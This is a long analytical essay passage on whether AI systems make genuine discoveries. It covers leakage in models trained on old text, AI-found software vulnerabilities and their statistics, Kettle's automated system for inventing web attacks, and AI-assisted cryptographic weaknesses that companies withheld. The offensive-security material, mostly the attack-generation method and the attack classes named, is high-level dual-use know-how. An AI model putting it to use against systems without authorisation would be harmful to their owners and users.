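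Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar with a model called Machina Mirabilis. He gave it descriptions of observations that had puzzled physicists, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to 张, the model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing physical-sounding phrases that imitated old texts. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. A model that succeeded with this help would have skipped much of the conceptual work, because the person asking knew which puzzle mattered and how to look at it.

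The answer about pulses may have had another source. 张 describes the training data as older than 1900, but the model card *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* says the version underlying the physics models was also trained on physics texts from before 1905. Planck introduced his packets of energy in 1900, so those texts could have discussed them. A second card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, says the standard base model includes some data from after 1900 and describes a stricter version without it.

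### How later knowledge leaks in

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) gives the fullest account of this problem. The model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. An earlier version's output nevertheless included facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and his New Deal laws. The current version's output includes facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, although the paper describes models of this kind as free of contamination by construction.

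Later text can get in when a library records the wrong date for a document, or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. Modern AI can also add modern facts when it transcribes old documents, though it is more accurate than older scanning software, which makes so many mistakes that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from its output as from human transcriptions. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to teach talkie to hold a conversation, and they admit that this shaped its behaviour in anachronistic ways.

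A leaked explanation is more dangerous to a physics test than a stray fact about Roosevelt, which is easy to notice and does little harm. If a 1950s textbook were misdated 1895, for instance, a model could learn the quantum explanation of the photoelectric effect and later appear to invent it.

Researchers look for leaks by measuring how surprised a model is by descriptions of events from different years. Surprise should rise after the cutoff, and for talkie it does, but a rise doesn't prove that the cutoff is clean. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese, found that surprise rose gradually, starting before the intended cutoff of 1840. It found a similar rise in other models of old text, whether or not their training data stopped in 1840. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) adds direct questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. It warns that even a correct answer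 about an event before the cutoff may come from an account written after the cutoff.

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't produce convincing results. According to the paper, only training a new model entirely on old text is guaranteed to avoid anachronism. Such models are small and weak. When Levine and colleagues released talkie in April 2026, they knew of no larger model of this kind, and the next one they planned was only at the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

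In their own test of new abilities, they gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of programs in a programming language created decades later, and asked them to write new ones. Every correct answer was a one-line program or a small change to an example. In one, talkie turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. This is generalisation from a few examples, but it is far from a scientific discovery.

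Failures by such weak models are poor evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. Researchers can test current models on papers published after their training data ends. *InquiTree* (2026) did this with a pool of 30 papers and found that AI agents did worse on research published after their cutoff than before it. It concludes that the agents retrieve and combine knowledge well but can't yet extend it reliably. The sample is small and some of the cutoff dates are estimates, but the result is what one would expect if memory had helped with the older papers.

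Simulated worlds avoid the problem of dates. 张 reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a specially trained model data from many imaginary solar systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different, incorrect law for each system. Researchers could also simulate a world with a law of gravity that no textbook contains, then test the largest current models on it without first removing a century of physics from their training data.

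## What kinds of software flaws AI finds

Researchers who train a model on old texts, or test it in a simulated world, can control what it knows and where it searches. They don't have that control in software security, but they have a much larger record, with tens of thousands of flaws a year in real programs, most with a public entry that lists type and date. This record is observational, because nobody assigned code at random to AI systems and people. If the two find different flaws, it may be because they searched different code.

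New classes of flaw are rare, as CSET notes, so even a long list of finds may well contain none. If one flaw in a thousand belonged to a new class, a search that found 271 flaws would still have a 76% chance of including none. That invented rate is probably too high, since it would mean about 40 new classes a year at the 2024 rate of publication.

### How many flaws AI has found

OpenSSL is a library that programs use to encrypt internet traffic. On 27 January 2026, its maintainers announced twelve previously unknown flaws, all found by an AI system built by the company AISLE. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISLE as saying that it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with 2025 CVE numbers. Three of the twelve had been in the code since 1998–2000, and one came from the older library that OpenSSL grew out of. Experts had audited this code for two decades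 and spent millions of hours of computing time on fuzzing, which means feeding a program random inputs and watching for crashes.

Anthropic's searches with Claude Mythos Preview also turned up very old flaws. Carlini and colleagues describe one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and a 16-year-old memory flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. They believed they had found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity, but could describe very few because fewer than 1% of their finds had been fully patched. Expert contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

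Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* attributes 22 security fixes in its Firefox 148 browser to a search with Claude Opus 4.6, and 271 in Firefox 150 to a search with an early version of Mythos Preview. According to daily.dev's summary of Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), 180 of the 271 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Part of the increase may come from the system Mozilla built around the models, which runs many searches in parallel and tests each suspected flaw.

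AI found less in curl, a well-tested tool for transferring data. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl's development, reported one confirmed flaw. Of 45 later AI findings, 41 pointed to real problems, but Stenberg describes them as mostly trivial and says no user had ever run into them.

The number of new flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Epoch AI (2026) calculates that notable organisations published about 2,500 flaws of high or critical severity in July, roughly five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. *SoK* (2026), an academic review, finds that CVE entries crediting a system based on a language model grew 8.8-fold a year between July 2025 and September 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 14.8. Some of that growth may have occurred because finders became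 more willing to credit AI.

Even for one company, the count depends heavily on what counts as a finding. VulnCheck, a security vendor openly sceptical of Anthropic, credits it with 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's 93,450, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were public and 217 marked as fixed. The ledger's total includes reports that maintainers may reject. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

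The smaller figure excludes flaws still waiting for a fix or a CVE number. Both figures also miss most of the work in Project Glasswing. In that project, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 so they could search for flaws before attackers did. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

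### Whether people could have found the same flaws

Mozilla reported that it knew of no category of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. It had also seen no flaw among those in Firefox that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. These findings suggest that the system had caught up with the best researchers but had not visibly surpassed them. Mozilla had long relied on such researchers to find what fuzzing missed, mostly by reasoning through the source code, but they are scarce and the work is slow. Mozilla says this kind of search now takes far less effort.

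AI systems seem to work mainly as those researchers do. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of bug reports in open-source projects, reports that 51.5% of AI-discovered bugs were found by reading source code, compared with 5.6% of those in ordinary reports. About two-thirds of ordinary reports came from people who hit a problem while using the software. AI's way of finding bugs therefore seems much closer to a professional code reviewer's than to that of the average person who reports a bug.

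Mozilla's second finding is a judgement made in hindsight. People who have read a clear report of a flaw can easily believe that a good researcher would have spotted it. Nobody had reported these flaws before. It would be stronger evidence if someone else had independently found the same ones.

Anthropic's ledger listed two findings as duplicates on 8 September and about 1,650 on 2 November, a sign that others were finding the same flaws. VulnCheck had warned that the longer findings wait, the more likely it is that someone else will find and fix them first. The jump probably also reflects a change in record-keeping, and some of the other finders may have used AI too, but others were at least able to find the duplicated flaws.

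Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, followed outside researchers who look for flaws in companies' software, often for a reward. Those who had worked only on the code of Glasswing companies reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were just as likely to remain active. This shift is consistent with the companies' own teams, now with Mythos Preview, finding many of the same flaws first. Some researchers may also have moved because they expected this.

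Finding the flaws did not always require the strongest model either. *HoF-Bench* (2026) took 95 published flaws that AISLE credits to its AI systems, including some in OpenSSL and curl, and ran ten other models on the vulnerable code. Across all runs, the models rediscovered most of the flaws, though no single run did. With four passes instead of one, a model typically found 12 to 20 more of them. This suggests that repeated attempts matter as much as insight. However, the researchers already knew that each piece of code contained a flaw, so the search was narrower than AISLE's, and a model may have seen published descriptions of some of the flaws.

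The age of a flaw is weaker evidence than it appears, because people may have paid very little attention to that part of the program. Carlini and colleagues ran their search on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000, and got several dozen other findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. They say that the FFmpeg flaw, which every fuzzer and reviewer had missed, points to a "qualitative difference" in what language models can do. It is convincing evidence of a difference from fuzzers, which don't read code, but much weaker evidence of a difference from a patient expert with time for a thousand attempts.

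Stenberg similarly wrote after the search of curl that AI tools find new instances of known kinds of error, and that none had yet reported a new kind. Mozilla goes further and expects that no future model will uncover "entirely new forms of vulnerabilities". It argues that people design software like Firefox in separate parts so that they can reason about it, and that its defects are therefore finite in number and understandable. It also warns that code written by AI could become too complex for people to follow.

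The argument is plausible for mistakes in a program's logic. But Kocher's timing attack could work even on code that was correct and easy to read. Noticing that a neglected property of a system matters for security can reveal a new class of flaw, and careful modular design does little to prevent such flaws.

### Securin's argument that AI finds different flaws

*Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026), written for the security vendor Securin, uses the public record to reach a different conclusion, that AI-found flaws are not "humans but faster". Verma argues that if AI were only speeding up human work, the mix of flaw types should look broadly like the mix in all CVEs from 2026. The article compares about 186 AI-found CVEs with the full set of 40,323 and finds a large difference. Memory corruption means a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and injection means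 it treats someone's input as a command. Verma gives two sets of percentages that disagree and doesn't explain why.

| Type of flaw | AI-found CVEs | All 2026 CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption, first set | 50.1% | 18.4% |
| Memory corruption, second set | 57.7% | 19.0% |
| Injection, first set | 4.2% | 23.0% |
| Injection, second set | 3.8% | 20.1% |

The number of AI-found CVEs also varies between 185 and 186. Memory corruption is roughly three times as common in the AI group on either set of figures, so the direction of the result doesn't change. But these discrepancies are a reason not to rely on the exact values. Securin also has a commercial interest in the message that companies' usual ways of ranking flaws have become unreliable.

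The phrase "humans but faster" can also mean either that AI finds the same types of flaw as people in the same proportions, which is what Verma tests, or that AI finds only types of flaw that people already knew, which is what matters for the upper rungs of the ladder. For example, memory corruption is one of the oldest and best-studied families of flaw. A system that found nothing else would have a very unusual mix of flaws, but it would still be finding only new instances of known types.

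Verma's other main claim is that attackers exploit AI-found flaws unusually often, but it is based on four cases among 185. In a larger count for the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%. According to The Next Web, that is about the rate for all flaws. Exploitation is also a poor guide to novelty, because attackers choose flaws that are useful to them.

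### How the choice of target changes the mix

Anthropic's researchers looked mainly for memory flaws, and Carlini and colleagues give four reasons. Operating systems and browsers are mostly written in programming languages that allow such flaws. People have audited this software so often that the easy flaws are gone, which makes those that remain a good test of a model. The team had long experience with memory corruption. Memory flaws are also easy to verify, because a standard tool detects when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. The team sent 112 flaws found by Opus 4.6 to Firefox, and all of them were real.

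No tool of that kind exists for a missing permission check, because the program runs normally and someone has to know who was supposed to have access to spot the flaw. An AI developer who wants thousands of reports without thousands of false alarms therefore has a strong incentive to look for memory flaws, even if the model is equally good at finding both kinds.

Mosk's data show how much the choice of software matters before AI is involved. Mosk classified CVEs published between January 2024 and March 2026, before Glasswing launched, by whose products they affected.

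| Group of flaws | Share that are memory flaws |
|---|---|
| Firms outside China and outside Glasswing | 15.5% |
| Glasswing firms | 33.0% |
| Chinese firms | 41.1% |
| Securin's AI-found CVEs, 2026 | 50.1% or 57.7% |

The Chinese group includes many flaws in home routers, and individual researchers found most of the flaws in that group. Looking at a different group of products can therefore more than double the share of memory flaws. The low figure in the first row also reflects a choice of targets. Mosk reports that a third of those flaws came from three organisations that catalogue flaws in small web applications and in plugins for WordPress, a program for building websites. Most of that third were injection flaws, which an AI company working on browsers and operating systems would rarely find.

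A preference for flaws that are easy to check can produce the rest of Securin's difference. If a fraction s of the flaws in some software are memory flaws, and each of these is k times as likely as any other flaw to get into the AI-found group, their share of that group will be

share = k × s ÷ (k × s + 1 − s)

At Glasswing firms s was 0.33. The share is then 50% with k = 2 and 58% with k = 2.8, which matches both of Verma's figures. This calculation assumes the model is no better at finding memory flaws than other kinds. Nobody has published the real value of k, but 2 or 3 would be modest for teams that deliberately concentrated on one type. The comparison is rough, since Mosk counts CVEs and Verma counts type labels, and a CVE can have several. Even so, the likelihood ratio of Securin's result is close to 1, because this mix would appear whether or not AI had a new way of finding flaws.

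### Larger and independent datasets

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also reports that AI is changing the types of flaw people discover, as well as the pace. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that half of the flaws Google considered likely AI finds would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the likely AI finds as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others, which leaves about 3% of each group above medium. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers pointing their agents at critical infrastructure instead of scanning broadly. It also warns that public data undercount AI finds.

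A sample from other projects shows a different mix of flaws. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) compared 469 GitHub security advisories in which AI had apparently helped with the repair with 13,199 others. The most common types in the AI group were server-side request forgery (11.1%, against 5.4% in the comparison group) and path traversal (10.7%, against 7.4%), both web flaws. Because these advisories record AI repairing flaws rather than finding them, they can't directly refute Securin. But they show that a profile that seems typical of AI can easily change with the projects sampled, and the study suggests that its pattern may reflect which projects adopted coding agents early.

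Mosk's main analysis handles the problem of targets better because it compares companies with their own past, and the 13 Glasswing firms made much the same products before and after they got Mythos Preview. Mosk measured how their monthly disclosures changed between October 2025 and September 2026, relative to 267 Chinese firms that could not use the model. The multiples below are converted from Mosk's logarithmic estimates.

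| Type of flaw | Growth at Glasswing firms, relative to Chinese firms |
|---|---|
| All flaws | 2.2 times |
| Memory flaws | 1.9 times |
| All other flaws | 2.2 times |
| Flaws that an automatic test can confirm | 2.3 times |
| Flaws that no automatic test can confirm | 2.1 times |

Memory flaws didn't grow fastest, as they should have if AI were especially good at finding them. The margins of error are wide, with a 95% interval for memory flaws of about 1.2 to 2.9, so Mosk's data can't rule out moderate differences between types. But they fit a general speed-up much better than they fit Verma's account of a system that concentrates on one part of the field.

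The last row is also a sign of progress. It includes broken login systems, weak cryptography and missing permission checks, and finding these requires understanding how the software is meant to behave. The CSET article had expressed doubt that AI-driven fuzzing could handle flaws in a program's business logic. A separate case also suggests progress with such flaws. In May 2026, Google identified a criminal group's exploit, probably developed with AI, for an unknown flaw. TechNadu's *Google Detects First Potentially AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* describes the flaw as one of high-level logic, not memory corruption.

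Mosk's study measures what happened when companies got access to the model, and the records don't show which flaws the model found. Flaws credited to the companies' own security teams rose from about 4 to 32 a month at the average Glasswing firm, but reports from outsiders, who had no access, also roughly tripled. The companies may also have changed which of their products they searched. Chinese firms had other AI tools, so the study compares more capable AI with less capable AI rather than with people working without AI.

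### What a zero-day proves

A zero-day is strong evidence that a model did not simply remember the flaw, as Carlini and colleagues argued, but it is not quite proof. Someone may have mentioned the flaw in a forgotten bug report that the maintainers missed but that ended up in the training data. A claim that a find is new therefore still needs a quick check for earlier mentions of the flaw.

A genuine find can also depend heavily on what the model has learned about similar flaws. *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of how Opus 4.6 works. Sometimes the model studies past fixes to look for similar mistakes that nobody fixed, and sometimes it recognises patterns that tend to cause problems. Human researchers routinely use both methods, which by design lead to flaws that resemble known ones. Anthropic also describes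 a third method, in which the model understands a piece of logic well enough to work out what would break it. This could in principle expose something unfamiliar, but elite researchers do the same and still mostly find known types of flaws.

If AI found a new kind of flaw, the catalogues could easily hide it. Whoever fills in a CVE entry has to choose from the types that already exist in CWE, so an unfamiliar flaw will probably end up under the nearest heading until someone proposes a new one. Comparisons like Verma's and Mosk's use those headings, so they can detect only changes in the proportions of known types. About 11,000 of the 177,104 flaws in Mosk's data have no known type. Most of these entries are probably incomplete, but experts looking for a new kind of flaw could start with the ones that credit AI.

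## Reports of new attack techniques and of weaknesses in cryptography

An expert who knows one family of attacks thoroughly can recognise an unfamiliar one without relying on a catalogue's categories. James Kettle, director of research at the web security company PortSwigger, used his expertise this way in a study he presented in August 2026. The study produced the best public candidate for a new class of flaw that an AI system proposed. The other serious candidates come from cryptography, where companies have kept some important findings secret.

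### Kettle's search for new web attacks

In *Can AI do novel security research?*, Kettle (2026) describes the HTTP Terminator, an automated system he built to invent ways of attacking websites and test whether they work. He aimed it at HTTP desync attacks, in which the servers behind a website lose track of which visitor a message belongs to. Kettle had revived interest in these attacks in 2019 and spent four years studying them. In the executive summary, PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), he explains that he would know if the system presented public knowledge as a new technique.

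He needed that expertise early on. When he asked a model directly for new techniques, many of the answers looked copied from his own published research. The best were still unoriginal but "obscure enough that they might look novel to someone new to the field". A less experienced judge might have mistaken them for discoveries.

Kettle got more variety by giving the model very short pieces of text as inspiration. The system broke 138 technical specifications into 15,000 fragments and generated 30,000 candidate attacks from them. It tried these on live websites whose owners allow such testing and confirmed roughly 700 vulnerable systems.

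Neither total measures novelty, because the 30,000 candidates are guesses and the 700 are systems rather than ideas. One candidate alone worked on more than 200 websites. Kettle says he would never have paid much attention to the passage that candidate came from. According to Risky Business' *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs* (2026), the system found several methods he hadn't thought of. Kettle considers an attack only a lead until it works on somebody else's live website. If it works on several different servers, he sees that as a sign of a real research discovery rather than one programmer's mistake. Most of the system's successes were new ways into a known class of attack, which puts them on the second or third rung, depending on how far each departs from published methods.

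Kettle also tested models on a technique he had invented but never published, so they couldn't have read about it.

| What the models received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A general question | 0% |
| A narrower question that ruled out one easy answer | 5% |
| An older technique of Kettle's as inspiration | 0% |
| The same inspiration, with the newer model GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% |

The older technique, which Kettle had adapted to invent the new one, made the earlier models do worse because they focused on the wrong feature of it. The rise to 30% is encouraging, but it is for one technique, and Kettle knew the answer when he narrowed the question.

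A 5% success rate is no great obstacle if a program can recognise successes automatically, because the system can try many times. The HTTP Terminator depended heavily on such a program, because the models made beginners' mistakes when they tried to turn a working idea into a full attack. Kettle advises researchers who want to avoid competing with AI to choose topics where automatic checking is extremely difficult.

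### Who discovered Shared-Parser Confusion

The class of flaw came from the stage that Kettle calls the discovery cascade, in which each finding becomes the starting point for the next. He had added a step in which he gave a model the evidence from a successful attack, asked it for hypotheses to explain the attack's success, and then asked whether any of them mattered beyond that attack. The model made useful small connections but struggled with larger ones that Kettle could see. But in some runs it proposed an explanation that applied far beyond the original case. Kettle named the resulting class Shared-Parser Confusion. The flaws arise when a program uses one parser, the part that reads incoming messages, for two purposes.

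This was a small-scale case of abduction, the form of reasoning that Zahavy says language models lack. Zahavy's claim concerns the axioms of scientific theories, so this case doesn't refute it.

Kettle says that the system proposed the idea and he validated it, and that "neither of us would have discovered it alone". WIRED put more weight on the human part, at least according to secondhand accounts of its report. *Can AI invent new attack techniques?* (Hughes, 2026), PortSwigger's own announcement, cites WIRED for the point that human experience and intuition still mattered most in the cascade. WIRED's headline, as reproduced by the aggregator WorldPing, is similar in emphasis, reading *The Most Dangerous AI Hacking Techniques Still Have Humans in the Loop*. PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, describes AI as a research partner rather than a replacement. It calls the HTTP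 research good but thinks Kettle's way of dividing the work is the bigger lesson.

These views are compatible. Kettle chose the field, wrote the questions, pressed the model for bolder answers and recognised which proposal mattered. But the central connection first appeared in the model's output, so the AI did more than carry out a human idea. If a doctoral student had proposed the explanation and a supervisor had recognised its importance, both would be credited on the paper.

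The study also found a previously unknown flaw in Apache Traffic Server, a widely deployed web product. Credit for this finding is harder to assign because nobody had the idea for it. The flaw was found because the model strayed from its instructions, Kettle's program added a random variation, and a detector he had just updated flagged the odd result.

Whether Shared-Parser Confusion is a new kind depends on earlier work. Kettle searched for precedents, and the closest he found was Orange Tsai's research on the Apache web server, which partly overlaps but did not generalise the idea to other servers. Kettle is unusually well qualified to judge this, but he also built the system, and Hughes's announcement promotes a PortSwigger product alongside the study. None of the outside reactions amounts to an independent audit of prior art. The case is fairly strong for a new combination but still tentative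 for a new kind. As evidence, Shared-Parser Confusion is closer to the invented example with a likelihood ratio of 3 than to the one with a ratio of 15.

Even so, it is a better candidate for a new class than anything Stenberg had seen when he wrote that AI tools had not yet reported a new kind of error. New classes are so rare that one plausible candidate in a year is notable. Kettle expects this one to lead to many more attacks in the coming years. His case will be stronger if other researchers find flaws of this kind in software he never tested. His system also found evidence of a second possible class, but he couldn't exploit it on a live website, so by his own standard it is still only a lead.

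### The HTTP/2 Bomb

The HTTP/2 Bomb, a flaw that researchers found with AI assistance, affects several widely used web servers. When Enterprise Security Tech reported on it, NGINX and Apache had fixes, but Microsoft IIS, Envoy and Pingora did not. If the flaw is a new combination of old techniques, as it has been described, it belongs on the third rung.

By Kettle's test, an attack that works on so many different servers is probably a significant discovery. But how widely an attack works is a measure of its importance, not its novelty. Patent law has a more useful test for novelty, which is whether a specialist would have expected the combination to work. The flaw had remained in programs that different teams maintain, which is some evidence that it wasn't obvious, though perhaps nobody had looked.

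Readers also can't tell from the label "AI-assisted" who thought of combining the techniques. Kettle's logs let him trace each finding to the text that inspired it. A similar record for the HTTP/2 Bomb would show whether a model proposed the combination or only helped people test it.

### Published results in cryptography

Much of cryptography relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a faster way to solve one of them, every program that relies on that problem becomes weaker, even if its code has no mistakes.

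RSA, one of the oldest cryptographic methods still in wide use, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had been 829 bits since 2020 and was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits with its agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. The factors are new instances, like a record prime, but the agents contributed a speed-up. The speed-up still matters for security because, according to Weis, many organisations with large numbers of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

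In November, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in legacy 1,024-bit RSA. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), agents guided by human experts found them within weeks. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1,024-bit keys in bulk. These could rank higher than the records because they concern how to attack RSA rather than how fast existing software runs. But a clever use of a known technique would fit that description as well as a new technique would.

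Reports of Anthropic's July 2026 work show how much wording can affect a result's apparent rank. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and had found "a new way to attack" a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* describes the AES result as a faster form of an existing line of attack. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a new idea may make a known line of attack faster. Anthropic's wording suggests a higher rank, and only a specialist who reads the attack can choose between the two descriptions.

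Checking whether an attack works is a separate problem. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify, because it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and anyone with the code can see it succeed. A modest speed-up like the AES result is harder to verify. A Lean proof can help, but experts often still have to check that it proves the right theorem. The HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet, but that measure of speed is little help in judging where the ideas came from.

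The strongest published candidate for a new kind of discovery in cryptography is a set of results on lattices, the mathematical objects behind several new encryption standards. Governments want these post-quantum standards in place before anyone builds a quantum computer powerful enough to break older methods such as RSA. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that in theory solves the problems behind two of the standards faster than any known method. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that unreleased Claude models produced the research. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption*, adds that a computer checked 132 main theorems in Lean.

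"Faster in theory" means faster once the problem is large enough. For example, a method that takes a million times n steps is faster than one that takes n² steps only when n is more than a million. At the sizes used in practice, Anthropic's algorithm is far slower than existing attacks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, estimated that it would need at least 10³⁰¹ operations.

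That makes the algorithm useless to an attacker, but it may still contain a new idea. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, calls it "a new line of attack" and explains that it exploits a feature of the problems that the most practical earlier attacks ignored. Theorists already knew about this feature, and in 2017 Ronald Cramer, Léo Ducas and Benjamin Wesolowski published a quantum algorithm that used it for a related problem. The result looks like at least a new combination of ideas, and because the papers are public, specialists can work out how much more it is.

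### The findings that two companies withheld

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat" in a separate notice, and that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. A threat can be significant without being immediate, but outsiders could not tell whether the officials meant that.

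On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", and that they were unrelated to the lattice papers. They withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards or said whether the findings weaken or completely break them.

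The phrase "underlying mathematics" is the most informative part of the announcement because it rules out the programming mistakes that make up most of AI's finds in software. Cryptographers have spent decades trying known methods on the main standards, so a weakness that one familiar method could expose is less likely to survive there than in a neglected program. A new combination of methods is therefore more plausible here than for typical software flaws, and the announcement is better evidence of discovery than another high count of them.

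How much better is unclear, because a "weakness" can be tiny. In 2011, Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published an attack that made full AES-128 only about four times easier to break, and people kept using AES. The phrase "have always existed" adds nothing, because it is true of every mathematical weakness.

The companies also did not say whether they had found the same weakness. If they found the same one, the result is more likely to be correct, but it may have been an obvious next step for any strong model. It could still be a major discovery, as calculus was when Newton and Leibniz invented it separately.

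Other public reactions are poor substitutes for the details. Both companies brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. This suggests they take the problem seriously, but a company would do the same after a dangerous speed-up of known work. In its guidance, the NSA offers 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap, but this doesn't establish that large RSA keys are safe, because officials protecting a secret may choose examples that don't reveal it. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the joint statement and lost the gain by mid-afternoon, so traders apparently had no better information.

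### How secrecy weakens the evidence

More findings may go unpublished. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies announced no pause, but they restricted access to what they had found. In their statement, they argued that other countries' laboratories are advancing too, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

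When companies withhold results, the absence of public discoveries is weaker evidence that AI isn't making them. Suppose that, in the invented example of an expert-confirmed new class of attack, companies withhold four out of five such findings, whether or not the experts are right about them. The probability of a public confirmation falls from 0.3 to 0.06 if AI makes discoveries, and from 0.02 to 0.004 if it only speeds up known work. A public confirmation would still be 15 times as likely in the first case as in the second, but its absence would lower a 20% confidence that AI makes discoveries only to 19%, instead of 15%.

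The delay could also be much longer than for software flaws, which finders can usually publish once a repair is available. Nobody can repair a mathematical weakness, so people have to replace the affected cryptography everywhere. Matishak and Martin report that a presidential order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish that replacement, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. If the companies waited until the last agency had finished, outsiders would learn the methods about nine years after the discovery.

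Companies could release some facts much sooner. For example, they could publish a document's digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the document without revealing its contents. When the document comes out years later, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram to establish that he had discovered it first.

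| What a company could publish | What outsiders would learn | What an attacker might learn |
|---|---|---|
| A fingerprint of the written result | That the company had it by that date | Almost nothing |
| Who first proposed the central idea | Whether to credit AI, people or both | Very little |
| A rung on the ladder, from independent experts who had read the result | How new the idea is | Whether known techniques are enough |
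| The number of attempts and their cost | Whether the result took a wide search | How hard it would be to repeat |
| The affected standard | How important the result is | Where to look |
| The method | Everything needed to judge its novelty | The attack itself |

The first three rows would be the most useful for showing whether AI is making discoveries, and they reveal relatively little. The third needs experts whom both the companies and the public trust. The Cryptography Incident Review Group has already assessed the lattice papers in public, and a similar panel could read secret results and publish only its verdict on their novelty.

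Companies can also publish new ideas through attacks that endanger nobody. Cryptographers have long tested ideas on deliberately weakened ciphers, as Anthropic did with AES. The company shared drafts of the lattice papers with independent cryptographers and the government on 16 November and published them two weeks later. This approach carries some risk, because an idea that works only on paper may be improved, as the review group expects in the lattice case. But the timing is good. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI is getting good at finding weaknesses just as the world is choosing replacements for its older methods. HAWK was still a candidate when Claude weakened it, so publishing the attack warned the people choosing a standard before anyone depended on HAWK.

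## What AI solutions to open mathematical problems contain

Mathematicians can read most AI proofs in full, because publishing a theorem is seldom dangerous. They can find the step that made a proof work and check whether it had a precedent, which outsiders can't do for the cryptographic findings that companies withheld. But they have a lot to read, because AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in 2026, including some of the most famous.

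### Solved problems from October 2025 to November 2026

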